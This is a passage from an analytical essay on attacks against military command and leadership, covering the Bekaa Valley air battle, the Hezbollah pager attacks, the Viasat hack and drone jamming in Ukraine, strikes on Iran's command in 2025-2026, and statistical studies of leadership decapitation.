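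Ivry also kept tight central control of his side from a command post in Tel Aviv. He could speak to any pilot by radio, and he let in one formation of four fighters at a time so that they would not shoot at each other. Central control therefore helped the side whose communications worked. A loosely controlled Israeli force might have been harder to jam but would probably have had more trouble telling friend from enemy in such a crowded sky.

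The CIA's *Military Lessons Learned by Israel and Syria From the War in Lebanon* (1984) found that Syria still trained its pilots in the same rigid tactics after the war, and that the Soviet Union had supplied an automated system to link its air defense network. The Syrians blamed their Soviet weapons rather than how they had used them. By Ivry's account, Syria's defense minister concluded that the next war would be fought with surface-to-surface missiles, which don't need a controller to guide them through an air battle.

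### Hezbollah, 2024

Ivry also said that every jammer faces a choice, because "you cannot jam it when you want to get information." Israel faced a similar choice with the communications of Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed armed movement in Lebanon. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, had asked members to avoid mobile phones because Israel monitored them. The National's *Lebanon pager explosions show Hezbollah is leaking like a sieve* (2024) explains that pagers were supposed to prevent this monitoring.

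Israel had hidden explosives in Hezbollah's pagers. On September 17, 2024, thousands of them beeped for a few seconds and exploded, mostly injuring faces and eyes. Civilian supporters as well as fighters carried the pagers, according to RUSI's *Nowhere to Hide* (2024). Handheld radios exploded the next day. World Israel News' *Pager, walkie-talkie attacks on Hezbollah harmed terror group’s military effectiveness* reports that the two attacks killed at least 37 people and wounded about 3,000.

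The radios were part of Hezbollah's emergency system for a war with Israel, so the attack disabled the main system and its reserve within two days. Israel had tampered with both kinds of device before they reached their users, so having two kinds did not give Hezbollah the usual protection against losing both at once. This common-mode failure also gave members a reason to distrust devices that Israel had never touched.

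StrategyPage's *Exploding Pagers*, a weaker source, reports that Israeli intelligence had been listening through Hezbollah's radios and that many of its officers opposed blowing them up. If this is right, Israel gave up a source of information in exchange for a period of confusion, which made sense only if it acted quickly during that period. *Exploding Pagers* dates Hezbollah's adoption of the radios to 2015, while The National (2024) puts the decision to use obsolete civilian radios at about 2022 or before.

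The Washington Institute (2024) reports that within days an airstrike killed Ibrahim Aqil, the head of Hezbollah's military operations, along with other senior commanders. Israel then began a much heavier bombing campaign, killed Nasrallah on September 27 and sent ground troops into southern Lebanon at the start of October.

Earlier killings had been more spread out. According to USIP's *Israeli Cyberattacks Cripple Hezbollah* (2024), Israel had already been linked to the deaths of at least 48 senior commanders since October 2023. Hezbollah still launched more than 8,000 rockets and 450 drones over those eleven months, so it could evidently replace commanders, or manage without them, when it lost them one at a time. The late September attacks were closer to Warden's parallel attack because they hit the leaders, the deputies and the means of appointing new ones in under two weeks.

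Hezbollah still did not collapse. Its fighters resisted the invasion near the border for two months, and on November 24 it fired about 250 rockets and other projectiles at Israel, one of its heaviest barrages of the war. A rocket crew with a hidden launcher and a known target needs little direction. But Hezbollah never managed the single massive salvo that Israelis had long feared, which would have required much more coordination. Lost communications may explain why, but Israel had also destroyed many of the launchers.

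Early estimates of how long the disruption would last varied. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group quoted by World Israel News, thought Hezbollah had few ways to restore long-range communications quickly. Analysts in an Associated Press report carried by The Independent expected Hezbollah to find workarounds, but thought the psychological effects would run deeper. Both could be right, since couriers can carry plans to villages but are too slow to direct a battle across southern Lebanon hour by hour.

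A ceasefire began on November 27, although Hezbollah had vowed to keep fighting until the war in Gaza ended. Israel got much of the political result it wanted even though Hezbollah could still shoot. It is impossible to tell how much the attacks on command contributed, because Israel also invaded Lebanon and bombed weapons stores across the country during the same period.

### Satellite modems and command posts in Ukraine

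Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine early on February 24, 2022. At about the same time, attackers broke into the system that managed KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat. Western governments later blamed Russia for the attack.

Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes how the attackers got in through a misconfigured remote-access gateway and reached the part of the network that operators used to control customers' modems. They then sent legitimate management commands to tens of thousands of modems at once, overwriting data that the modems needed to connect. The attack worked by corruption rather than jamming, and it exploited the central control channel through which operators managed every modem.

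Viasat had largely stabilized the network within hours, but The National Interest's *Russo-Ukrainian War Highlights Cyber Threats to Satellite Communications* reports that many of the damaged modems were still offline more than two weeks later. By March 30 Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements. The attack also cut the remote connection to about 6,000 wind turbines in Germany, which kept generating electricity because they could run without it.

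Viktor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian communications official, told Zero Day in *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications* that the army relied mainly on land lines, which still worked, and used satellite links as a backup. He was clarifying his earlier remark about a "really huge loss in communications" at the beginning of the war, which many people took to mean that the army had lost contact with its units. Critics objected that land lines don't reach soldiers at the front and that a backup matters most when the enemy is jamming radios. Zhora also had an obvious reason to play down the damage. But someone who had worked with the Ukrainian military told Zero Day that it had too little Viasat equipment for the loss to have a huge effect, and mobile phones never went down.

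Russian jamming did more harm in some places. Zero Day cites a Washington Post report in which Colonel Leonid Khoda, who commanded Ukraine's 1st Tank Brigade, described military communications as "completely paralyzed". Commanders had to travel to their troops to give orders. Yet Khoda's brigade helped hold the city of Chernihiv against an attacking Russian army. The jamming slowed the defenders, but they could still see what they had to hold, and their commanders could still reach them by road.

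Ukraine in turn attacked Russian command posts and killed several generals in the first months of the war. In June 2022, Ukraine received American guided rockets with a range of about 80 kilometers. Russian forces then moved their larger headquarters farther back and relied more on bunkers and cables. This protected the staffs but put them farther from the battle.

In July 2023, in the middle of Ukraine's offensive in the south, a missile killed Lieutenant General Oleg Tsokov, a deputy commander of the Russian military district responsible for that front. The timing should have helped Ukraine, but the Russian line held. Its soldiers were defending minefields and trenches they had prepared months earlier, so they could do a great deal under the old plan, like the entrenched Iraqis in Kuwait before the ground war. Killing one general in a large command structure also did much less damage than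 the strike at La Caine.

### Jammers and drones

Small attack drones depend on their communication links far more than soldiers do. In the common type, a pilot watches live video from the drone's camera and steers the drone into a target by radio. If jamming blocks the commands, the drone may crash or drift away, and if it blocks the video, the pilot can't see where to steer.

The defender has an advantage at the end of the flight because the drone is then much closer to the jammer than to the pilot. Suppose the pilot is 10 kilometers from the drone, and a jammer of equal power sits on a truck 100 meters from the drone. The jammer is 100 times closer, so by the formula its noise reaches the drone 10,000 times as strongly as the pilot's commands. Hills and trees can weaken the pilot's signal further as the drone descends. So a small jammer on one vehicle can be worth having even if it is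 useless a few kilometers away.

Both armies first changed frequencies, and each built jammers to cover the other's new ones. Both also flew relay drones to bring the signal closer. Neither method removes the need for a radio link, so each gives an advantage only until the other side adapts.

Russian forces began using fiber-optic drones in large numbers in 2024, and Ukraine followed. Each drone unreels a thin glass fiber that carries commands and video, so radio jammers cannot disrupt either. The pilot keeps full control and a clear picture until impact. However, the spool adds weight, the fiber limits the drone's range and can snag or break, and the enemy may trace a fiber lying across a field back to the pilot.

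Onboard guidance removes the need for a link to the pilot. In a simple version, the pilot flies by radio until the target is in view and marks it on the screen. Software in the drone then compares camera images and steers to keep the target centered, so jamming over the last few hundred meters comes too late to stop the attack. By 2026 both armies were using radio, fiber and onboard guidance. More ambitious systems could also help to find and identify targets, so that the machine makes part of the choice of target.

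This resembles pre-delegation more than command by intent, because the software is authorized to continue the attack after losing contact but can't take into account why the pilot chose the target. If the truck turns out to be an ambulance, the pilot can still steer away a drone controlled by fiber, but not one that has lost its radio link. An enemy may also try smoke or a decoy instead of jamming. If thousands of drones run the same software, a decoy that fools one may fool many.

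### Tight control and quick exploitation

| Attack | How much the force needed the link | How the attacker used the gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| La Caine | Another headquarters knew the battle | No large attack timed to the raid | New command by morning |
| Bekaa Valley | Pilots needed constant guidance | Shot them down within minutes | Paralysis in the air |
| Hezbollah | Crews needed little, large operations a lot | Killed leaders, bombed and invaded | Persistence with less coordination |
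| Viasat | Mostly a backup | Invaded the same morning | Army stayed coordinated |
| Radio-controlled drones | Nearly total | Nothing further needed | Drone usually lost |

Forces that depended more on outside control tended to fail faster. The pilots and the radio-controlled drones could do almost nothing useful alone, and they failed fastest. Following up an attack quickly seems to matter only when the attack has opened a gap in the enemy's command. Russia could hardly have followed up the Viasat attack faster, but the Ukrainian army had other communication links. Israel exploited a much larger gap against Hezbollah and still faced fighters who could carry on locally.

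A force's dependence on a particular link is a better guide to its vulnerability to these attacks than how tightly it is controlled. Israel's air force exercised very close control in 1982, as the pilot of a fiber-optic drone does, and both used links that are hard for the enemy to break. The German high command also had tight control in 1944, but its worst delay came while its communications were working.

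It is also hard to tell whether attacking command caused a victory, because an attacker who can exploit a gap within minutes or days usually has better intelligence, more aircraft and better-trained people, and might have won without attacking command. Israel carried out the two clearest examples of quick exploitation here, one after more than a year of rehearsals and the other after long infiltration of its opponent. Clary reports that even the Israelis warned against generalizing from the Bekaa, where most of the missile batteries were in known positions and Israel had a numerical advantage throughout.

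The choice of cases probably makes attacks on command look more effective than they are. The Allied investigators examined a series of raids on suspected German headquarters and returned to La Caine for a detailed study because it was the most successful. A fair estimate of how well such attacks work would have to include the raids that hit an empty building and the jamming that an operator defeated by changing channels and had no reason to record.

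## Iran's command system under attack in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 and 2026 attacks on Iran are a rare case of two strikes on the same force's command under roughly comparable conditions. In June 2025 Israel killed most of Iran's top commanders, and Iran took about 18 hours to fire its first missiles in reply. On February 28, 2026, Israel and the United States killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several of the new commanders, and Iran fired back within hours.

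Iran has a regular army and a separate force, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which protects the regime and runs the country's missile program. Most of what outsiders know about how the two forces performed comes from the governments at war. Iran also cut off its internet in both wars, so outsiders could count the missiles that arrived but mostly had to guess who had ordered the launches.

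### The June 2025 war

Israel attacked early on June 13. Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Strikes Iran* lists among the dead Mohammad Bagheri, the chief of staff of the armed forces; Hossein Salami, the head of the Guards; and Gholam Ali Rashid, who ran the wartime headquarters, Khatam al-Anbiya. Israel also killed Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' missiles and drones. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform*, Israel adjusted the strike on him as he moved from an office to a nearby apartment. Israel deliberately spared the political leadership, so Khamenei could name successors to Bagheri, Salami and Rashid the same day.

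Iran's reply was slow and small. Rezaei, Reddy and colleagues (2025), tracking the war for the Institute for the Study of War, recorded that Iran launched more than 100 drones after about six hours, none of which reached Israel, and fewer than 100 missiles in two waves after about 18 hours. They judged the disruption of Iran's command "temporary and limited". Fortune (2025) cites the institute's report that Iran had planned to fire 1,000 missiles but had managed only about 200 by the second day, because Israel had destroyed or damaged launchers and silos. In 2026 the institute attributed the initial delay to disrupted command. Both explanations could be true, since killing commanders can delay a response and destroying launchers can reduce its size.

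In *Iranian Ballistic Missile Estimates*, written for JINSA, a pro-Israel American research group, Cicurel (2025) counted the missiles Iran fired in each wave. On the first three nights, Iran fired 20 to 33 missiles per wave. It then mixed waves of one to three missiles with waves of 15 to 25, and in the last two days it fired only one or two at a time. Iran fired 574 missiles in total over the twelve days.

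Lost launchers explain much of this decline but probably not all of it. Iran fired about 200 missiles on the first night and averaged 14 a day over the last four days. By Israeli estimates, it had 350 launchers before the war and 100 at the end. If each surviving launcher had kept firing at the first night's rate, Iran would have fired about 57 missiles a day, four times as many as it did. This comparison is rough, because no force could sustain its first-night rate every day. JINSA's *Shielded by Fire* (2025) also puts the prewar number of launchers higher, at nearly 500, and with that figure the expected rate would be only about three times the actual one.

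Reddy, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Iran Update Special Report, June 18, 2025, Evening Edition*, report that the Israeli military attributed the gap to Iran's trouble coordinating large attacks, not to Iran saving missiles. Cicurel suggests that Iran kept waves small because each launch gave away a launcher's position, and small waves exposed fewer launchers at a time. Even a commander with perfect communications might have done the same. Small waves did not make each missile less effective. On June 22, 10 of 27 missiles hit populated areas, compared with about one in ten over the whole war, probably because Iran had switched to better missiles and cluster warheads.

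Iran's last major decision of the war is hard to explain without central control. Eisenstadt (2025) reports in *Iran's Retaliation* that after American bombers dropped 14 bombs on Iranian nuclear sites, Iran fired exactly 14 missiles at an American air base in Qatar. Iran meant this response to avoid further escalation, and the war ended within hours. Someone in Tehran could evidently still choose a target and a number of missiles, and get crews to follow those orders.

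### Mosaic defense

Iran had been preparing for attacks on its command for about twenty years. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 had shown how quickly Saddam Hussein's centralized army could collapse. A Guards general, Mohammad Ali Jafari, responded with a doctrine Iran calls mosaic defense, which The Soufan Center (2026) dates to 2005. As head of the Guards from 2007, Jafari reorganized them into 31 provincial commands. According to Riboua's *The Regime Is Unraveling*, each command has its own weapons stores, supply lines and authority delegated in advance. The Indian research center CAPSS (2026) says about ten regional headquarters reportedly sit above them.

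The doctrine also covers succession. *Iran's Counter-Triad and the End of Predictable Escalation*, a weaker source from The Diplomatic Insight, reports that every command post has four replacements chosen in advance. *How Iran's regime maintains its grip on power despite devastating losses*, by George and Ledur, cites European and Arab officials who said, less specifically, that Iran had lined up several people to replace any key figure. Having replacements ready should help Iran withstand decapitation, and pre-delegation should help units keep fighting when they are isolated.

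Jafari planned for a ground invasion. In RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses*, the defense analyst Farzin Nadimi explains that provincial commanders were supposed to fight invaders alongside the Basij, a volunteer militia. A commander cut off from Tehran could do that with local fighters on familiar roads. But firing a missile at a base hundreds of miles away requires a specialized crew and the target's coordinates, and getting several missiles past air defenses may require coordinating launch times with other crews.

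The missile force is also a separate branch of the Guards with its own chain of command. Giustozzi (2026), who has sources inside the Guards, reports in *Managing chaos* that the Guards' headquarters gave up direct control of all the branches when the second war began, and each branch then decentralized internally. So the 31 provincial commands may explain less about Iran's missile fire than many accounts of the war suggest.

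### The killing of Khamenei

By 2026 Israel was much better at finding leaders than the United States had been in Iraq in 2003. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Israel had recruited insiders, hacked street cameras and payment systems, and used a new AI system to search the data for leaders' movements. Iran had made this easier by routing its communications through central hubs so that it could cut its citizens off from the internet. Officials' messages passed through the same hubs, where a hidden intruder could collect them.

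Khamenei met his closest advisers almost every week. When Israel learned that a meeting on February 28 had moved from the evening to the morning, the attackers moved the start of the war. They killed Khamenei above ground at his residence and seriously injured his son Mojtaba, who survived. The first day's attacks also killed the chief of staff, the defense minister and Mohammad Pakpour, who had led the Guards since Salami's death. By the end of March, Israel counted more than 250 other senior officials killed.

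The Institute for the Study of War cites an American official's figure of nearly 900 US and Israeli strikes in the first 12 hours. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* puts the number of targets in the first 24 hours at over 1,000 for the United States and 750 for Israel. Defenders of Warden's theory would have trouble saying that this bombing was too light to test parallel attack, as they can say of the bombing of Baghdad in 1991. However, many of the targets in Iran were missile sites and air defenses.

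| | June 2025 | From February 28, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Surprise attack | Weeks of visible American build-up |
| Supreme leader | Survived and named successors | Killed in the opening strikes |
| First missiles | After about 18 hours | Within hours |
| Main targets | Israel | Gulf states, American bases and Israel |
| Barrages at Israel on the first day or night | 20 to 33 missiles | Mostly small, though counts differ |
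| Launchers out of action | About 70% in 12 days | About 75% in the first days |

### Launch rates after the first day

JINSA's *Iran’s Missile Launches Have Fallen Sharply Since Start of War, Data Shows* counts 428 ballistic missiles and 345 drones fired at Israel and the Gulf states combined on February 28. Most of the barrages at Israel were small. The Institute for the Study of War counted 20 barrages, reportedly of two to four missiles each, while The Jerusalem Post described about ten, some with a dozen missiles or more.

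The two also disagree about the next day. The Institute for the Study of War counted only four barrages and suggested that Iranian units might be struggling to coordinate. The Jerusalem Post thought that Sunday morning's fire was the heaviest so far and that Iran had needed a few hours to organize it. A few large barrages would fit both descriptions, but Israeli censors withheld the figures that would resolve the disagreement.

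By the fifth day of the war, Iran's missile fire had fallen by 90 percent. JINSA's *Iran's Missile Firepower Has Almost Run Out* attributed the drop to the loss of about 75 percent of Iran's launchers and predicted that Iran would lose the ability to hit Israel within about a week. But the Financial Times' *How Iran keeps firing missiles under bombardment* reports that in early April, five weeks into the war, Iran was still firing seven to 15 missiles a day at Israel, about the same rate as since the third day. On April 4 the United Arab Emirates reported 79 missiles and drones in 24 hours, its highest count since March 8.

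Armstrong (2026) put Iran's total in the second war at 5,400 or more missiles and drones, with less than a tenth aimed at Israel. Comparing the two wars only by the missiles that reached Israel would therefore miss most of Iran's attacks in the second.

### Why Iran kept firing

Iran's government credits mosaic defense for its ability to keep fighting. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said on the second day of the war that bombing the capital had no effect on that ability, according to The National's *Iran's 'mosaic defence'*. The speed of Iran's first response supports him, since crews don't normally fire within hours if the commander who must give permission is dead. But mosaic defense may not fully explain that speed, because Iran had the same 31 commands in June 2025, when it took 18 hours to launch its first missiles.

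Carvalho and Rego (2026), in *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command*, think the doctrine seemed to work only the second time because surprise threw Iran's command into chaos in 2025, whereas the American build-up in early 2026 gave it time to plan. Iran had moved launchers to its southern coast, and Khamenei had reportedly discussed who would run the country if he died. George and Ledur write that Iran reorganized its forces after the first war because it expected more attacks on its leaders. Khamenei still died, but the warning probably helped the missile crews.

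Other things also changed between the two wars. In the second, Iran fired mostly at the Gulf states, which are within reach of its shorter-range missiles. It had 6,000 to 8,000 of these, compared with about 2,000 that could reach Israel. Israel's opening attack in 2025 killed Hajizadeh, the head of the missile force, while the first published lists of the dead in 2026 do not include his successor. Losing a supreme leader may delay a missile launch less than losing the head of the missile force. Because of these differences, the comparison cannot show how much pre-delegation contributed, but it does show that having provincial commands was not enough.

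The low rate of fire after the first days was probably due more to the loss of launchers than to damage to command. However, as in 2025, fire fell faster than the number of launchers. Losing 75 percent of them should have left a quarter of the original fire, but only a tenth remained. CSIS thinks that broken command may have contributed, particularly to the initial drop, and that Iran may also have been rationing its missiles. Giustozzi's sources in the Guards say they were rationing, but they would probably say so even if it were untrue. An Israeli official told Ynet that some Iranian commands were firing more than others and that motivation was declining, but Israel also had an interest in that account.

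The estimates of destroyed launchers may also be too high. Israel counted launchers as out of action when it had only blocked the tunnels they were in, and Iran could dig some of them out. By late March the United States could confirm the destruction of only about a third of Iran's missiles.

Araghchi's remarks also support a less flattering explanation, that units kept firing without coordinating. He said on March 1 that they were "independent and somewhat isolated" and acting on general instructions given in advance. Sources told an anti-regime outlet that some commanders had stopped reporting to their bases for fear of strikes. But a European official thought the men might have had orders to stay away from barracks, in which case their absence would be a sign of discipline.

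Iran's attacks later in March are better evidence. After Israel bombed nuclear sites at Natanz, Iran struck Dimona, the Israeli town known for its nuclear facilities. After Israel hit Iran's South Pars gas field, Iran attacked a gas plant in Qatar. Raz Zimmt, a former Israeli intelligence analyst, told the Financial Times that the first barrages followed advance plans but that these later attacks required orders. Even a crew with standing permission to answer an attack on Natanz would have needed to hear about it, and a soldier in the desert would not necessarily know, so some communication link must have survived. Crews may have used field telephones, messengers or a military fiber-optic network. These are slow or limited in reach, but a retaliatory strike can wait a few hours.

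Giustozzi reports that the Guards changed their war plan twice in the first days. They had planned a massive attack on Israel, replaced it with a limited response, and after Khamenei's death decided to spread the war across the Gulf and drive up oil prices. His sources also describe a hidden command structure, which would explain why Pakpour's death made little difference. If so, part of Iran's resilience came from hiding its central command rather than operating without one.

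On the first day, Iran seems to have acted on plans and permissions given in advance, and within a few weeks on at least some central direction. But it could not, or chose not to, mass its fire. Frank McKenzie, a former American commander in the region, had worried about volleys of 250 missiles against a single air base, and none came. As with Hezbollah in 2024, lost launchers and lost coordination could each explain the absence of massed fire.

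### The cost of acting without orders

The clearest sign that local units chose their own targets is a drone attack on Oman, which had mediated between Iran and the United States. Araghchi said the attack was "not our choice". On March 4 Turkey intercepted an Iranian missile, and the next day Azerbaijan accused Iran of sending drones at an airport. Iran's military chief denied both attacks. RFE/RL quotes experts who warned that decentralized units were more likely to make navigation errors and fire without coordinating. None of this proves that a local commander chose the targets, and Iran's government would have an obvious reason to blame one if it had ordered an attack on a neutral country itself.

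On March 7 President Masoud Pezeshkian apologized to the Gulf states on television and promised that the attacks would stop, but they continued. Riboua, who works at the conservative Hudson Institute, sees this as proof that pre-delegation had left politicians answering for a military they did not control. It is weak evidence about pre-delegation, because Iran's president does not command the Guards. According to Giustozzi, they had already told Pezeshkian to concentrate on the civilian government. Attacks on Saudi Arabia increased at about the time he apologized, and over three weeks nearly 70 percent of the drones and missiles that the Saudis reported intercepting were heading for the country's main oil region or for oil sites. That looks more like the Guards' policy of raising oil prices than like local commanders choosing their own targets.

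A ceasefire is a better test of whether anyone could restrain these units. The main exchange of fire stopped in April, so most crews evidently received the order to stop. Iran and the United States signed an interim agreement in June, and China Daily's *Truce comes under strain as US, Iran trade strikes* (2026) describes each side accusing the other of breaking it within two weeks. In July a shot hit a commercial ship in the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the world's oil, and the United States responded with strikes. Associated Press' *US military says it is striking Iran in response to attack* (2026) reports that Iran called the shot a warning to a vessel on an unauthorized route and declared the strait closed again. Tehran defended the shot as enforcement of its own rules, so this breach at least does not look like the act of a unit out of control.

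### The regime and its forces by December 2026

The evidence that the regime survived is much stronger than the evidence that its forces stayed coordinated. By March 1, an interim council of three had taken over Khamenei's duties. Israel bombed the building of the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, but its members were meeting online, and they chose Mojtaba Khamenei. Six days into the war, European and Arab officials saw no significant defections and no uprising. The police and the Basij kept patrolling. Patrols need less coordination than a missile campaign because men on motorbikes can scatter when their headquarters is bombed and return to the streets afterwards.

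At the end of March, even Israeli officials described the regime as battered but stable. Many of those killed had more militant successors, a risk Pape had raised.

It is less clear who makes the decisions. *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession* (Perry, 2026) reported in August that Mojtaba Khamenei was still badly wounded and that the Guards might dominate key decisions. *Tehran Games* (Azizi, 2026), written on December 5, argues that the new leader is consolidating his own power. Nobody has seen him in public since the strike, and he communicates only through written messages and deputies. In August he put Mohsen Rezaei, who led the Guards in the 1980s, in charge of the council that sets national security policy. Written orders from an unseen leader can hold a state together, but outsiders can't easily tell who wrote them.

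Iran can still set terms and hold to them. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports that on December 4 Iran's top security official called seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable. But Iran's forces do not fully control the strait. The United States is blockading Iranian ports and says it has guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out of the Gulf in recent months. It also destroyed two mine-laying drones within a week. A few drones and mines can keep shipping companies afraid, and using them takes far less coordination than the volleys McKenzie worried about.

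## Comparative and statistical studies of attacks on leaders

Iran's government survived the death of Ali Khamenei, but one war cannot show how often governments survive such a loss, or what Iran would have done if he had lived. Several researchers have studied large numbers of attacks on leaders to see what usually follows. They disagree even about whether losing a leader makes a group more or less likely to collapse.

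*Operations Against Enemy Leaders* (Hosmer, 2001) compares operations against the leaders of enemy states since the Second World War. Direct attacks, coups and rebellions had only limited success, and some of the successes turned out badly for the attacker. Rebellions sometimes provided bargaining leverage, but direct attacks and coups did little to coerce or deter. Invasions worked best, as one would expect, since an invader has an army in the country to support a new government. The comparison helps a government choose between methods, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the attacker had left the leader alone.

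### Groups that lost leaders and groups that did not

In 2009 the political scientist Jenna Jordan compared terrorist groups that had lost leaders with groups that had not, using 298 cases from 1945 to 2004. She later summarized the results in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Can Al-Qa`ida Survive Bin Ladin's Death?* Of the groups whose leaders governments had killed or arrested, 53 percent fell apart, compared with 70 percent of the groups that never lost a leader this way. She concluded that decapitation is ineffective in general and often counterproductive against older, larger, religious and separatist groups.

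This comparison is flawed because a group has to last for some time before anyone can catch its leader. Suppose that 200 groups form in the same year and that losing a leader has no effect. Half of them collapse within ten years. Governments then arrest the leaders of 50 of the 100 survivors, and over the next ten years half of the remaining groups collapse, whether or not they have lost a leader. In total, 25 of the 50 groups with arrested leaders have collapsed (50 percent), compared with 125 of the other 150 (83 percent), so the arrests appear to have helped groups survive even though they had no effect.

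Jordan also compared groups of similar age, which should reduce this distortion. The gap shrank to 7 percentage points for groups under 20 years old but was about 20 points for groups between 20 and 30, so the distortion may not explain her whole result.

Price (2012), in *Targeting Top Terrorists*, used a survival model to study 207 groups from 1970 to 2008 and 204 killings or captures of their top leaders. In each year, the model compares only groups that still exist, and it counts a group as having lost its leader only from the year of the loss. Price counted a group as ended once it had gone two years without a violent attack. Groups that had lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end in a given year as groups that had not, depending on how long he assumed the effect of the loss would last.

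In a further model, the effect shrinks as a group gets older. With t as the group's age in years, Price's formula for how many times likelier a group is to end after losing its leader is:

ratio = e^(2.17 − 0.073t)

This gives a ratio of about 8.8 for a new group, 4.2 after ten years and 2.0 after twenty. Price thought the loss might have no effect by twenty years, presumably because the estimate at that age is too uncertain to rule this out.

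Even the raw figures of the two studies show opposite patterns. About 70 percent of Price's groups that lost a leader had ended by 2008, compared with between 50 and 60 percent of the others. One likely reason for the difference between the studies is that Price included only groups with at least four attacks and one death, apart from a few on official terrorist lists. He left out groups like the Autonomous Decorators, whose one recorded attack was throwing bags of paint at the German interior ministry. Governments don't hunt the leaders of such groups, and the groups soon disappear, so a study that includes many of them will find that groups whose leaders are left alone collapse quickly.

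Price's method could also err in the other direction, by overstating the effect of losing a leader. Police often find a leader because members have started to defect or inform, and a group in that condition may be about to end anyway. Price controlled for national wealth, allied groups and several other factors, but he had no measure of whether a group was already failing.

### Successful and failed attempts

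Comparing successful attempts with failed ones largely avoids this problem. In *Hit or Miss?*, Jones and Olken (2009) studied 298 attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004. A country where someone shoots at the president probably differs from a peaceful one in many ways, but whether the bullet hits is largely luck. Conditions before the attempt should therefore be similar whether the leader died or survived, so later differences between the countries probably result from the death. After an assassin killed an autocrat, the country was 13 percentage points more likely to move toward democracy in the following year than after a failed attempt.

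Johnston (2012), in *Does Decapitation Work?*, applied this idea to guerrilla wars. He found 118 attempts to kill or capture top rebel leaders in 90 campaigns between 1975 and 2003, of which 46 succeeded. A campaign was 27 percentage points more likely to end in a year with a successful attempt than in a year with only failed ones, and the government was 32 points more likely to win. These effects are large, since in an average year only about 9 percent of campaigns ended and governments won about 5 percent. But the estimates are imprecise, and given Johnston's margin of error, the true increase in the chance of a campaign ending could plausibly be from 12 to 43 points.

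The design still assumes that success doesn't depend on how the war is going. Some outcomes look like pure luck. In 1916 American agents poisoned the coffee of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa, who drank at least half of it and became only mildly ill. But in Johnston's data 64 percent of raids and sweeps succeeded, compared with 29 percent of bombings, and a government that can send soldiers to a rebel leader's house may already be winning. The estimates barely changed when Johnston controlled for the type of attempt. He also checked whether successes and failures came from similar countries and terrain, and found that only population differed noticeably, but none of the things he checked measured who was winning.

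Another difficulty is that annual data don't show the order of events within a year. Johnston's list of successful removals includes Jonas Savimbi, whom Angola's army killed in February 2002. Savimbi's movement signed a ceasefire that April, so his death could have helped bring it about. The list also includes Velupillai Prabhakaran, the leader of the Tamil Tigers, whom Sri Lankan troops killed in May 2009 as they overran the last of his territory. Both cases look like a removal followed by the end of a war, but Prabhakaran died because the army had already won.

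Successes and failures could also differ because failed attempts make matters worse, for example by killing civilians. To check this, Johnston compared both with similar years without an attempt. Successes still raised the chance of the campaign ending by 28 percentage points, while failures lowered it by at most 3 points, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. This comparison is less reliable than his main one because governments choose when to make an attempt.

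### How Jordan and Johnston can disagree

Jordan reviewed both of her critics in *Article Review 15* (2012). She praised their methods but objected that Johnston had studied insurgencies, which need not attack civilians, so his cases differed from hers. In her view, he had counted only top leaders, on whom insurgencies may depend most heavily, and his data stopped in 2003, so they missed many later removals that had not destroyed the group. She also argued that failed attempts are a poor substitute for groups that nobody attacked. Johnston had already answered part of this objection by including a comparison with years without attempts.

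Her later work supports her point about top leaders. For her 2019 book, *Leadership Decapitation*, she collected data on 1,276 attacks on the leaders of 180 groups between 1970 and 2016. According to Miller (2023), she found that removing a top leader reduced a group's terrorist activity more than removing people just below the top. A study that mixes the two will therefore find a weaker effect than Johnston did, even if both researchers are right about their own cases.

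They also set different standards for success. By Price's account, Jordan's 2009 test was whether a group collapsed within two years of losing its leader. Johnston asked whether successful attempts to remove a leader made a campaign more likely to end than failed attempts did. If a removal raises the chance of victory this year from 5 percent to 37 percent, it has helped a great deal, but the war still continues in 63 percent of cases. Johnston warned against treating decapitation as a complete solution. In her review, Jordan answered the complaint that two years is too short by noting that if a group ends ten years after losing its leader, it may well have ended for another reason.

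This explains how one researcher can find that most groups survive and another can find that removing leaders helps. It doesn't explain Jordan's stronger finding that removals make collapse less likely. That finding depends on comparing groups that lost leaders with groups that didn't, so the example of the 200 groups is a good reason to doubt it.

In the 2019 book, Jordan mainly measured attacks instead of collapse, but attack data can be badly incomplete. In *Book Review Roundtable* (Tankel, Whiteside and colleagues, 2021), Craig Whiteside, a specialist on Islamic State, objected to her figure of five attacks by al-Qaeda in Iraq during 2006. He had collected 1,104 statements that the group and its successor released that year, and more than 90 percent of them claimed at least one attack. Jordan's figure came from a global database built largely from news reports, which miss many attacks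 in a civil war. American forces killed the group's leader, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, that June, and a count that misses nearly every attack cannot show whether attacks rose or fell after his death. Whiteside still agreed with her conclusion and thought that better data would have strengthened it.

### What makes a group resilient

The three main researchers also tested which groups withstand the loss of a leader.

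| Feature | Jordan (2009) | Price | Johnston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Older groups resist, and none over 40 years old collapsed | Effect halves by ten years and may vanish by twenty | Effect may be larger in wars longer than ten years |
| Size | Removal rarely works above 500 members | No difference | Not tested |
| Religion | Religious groups resist | Religious groups suffer more than nationalist ones | No clear difference, from ten Islamist cases |
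| Killing or capture | Killing a top leader works more often | Both work | Only killing has a clear effect |

Age is the most reliable of these predictors. Johnston's contrary result is based on only 27 observations from long wars. Jordan objected that he grouped all campaigns longer than ten years together, while she and Price both found that the big change comes at about twenty years.

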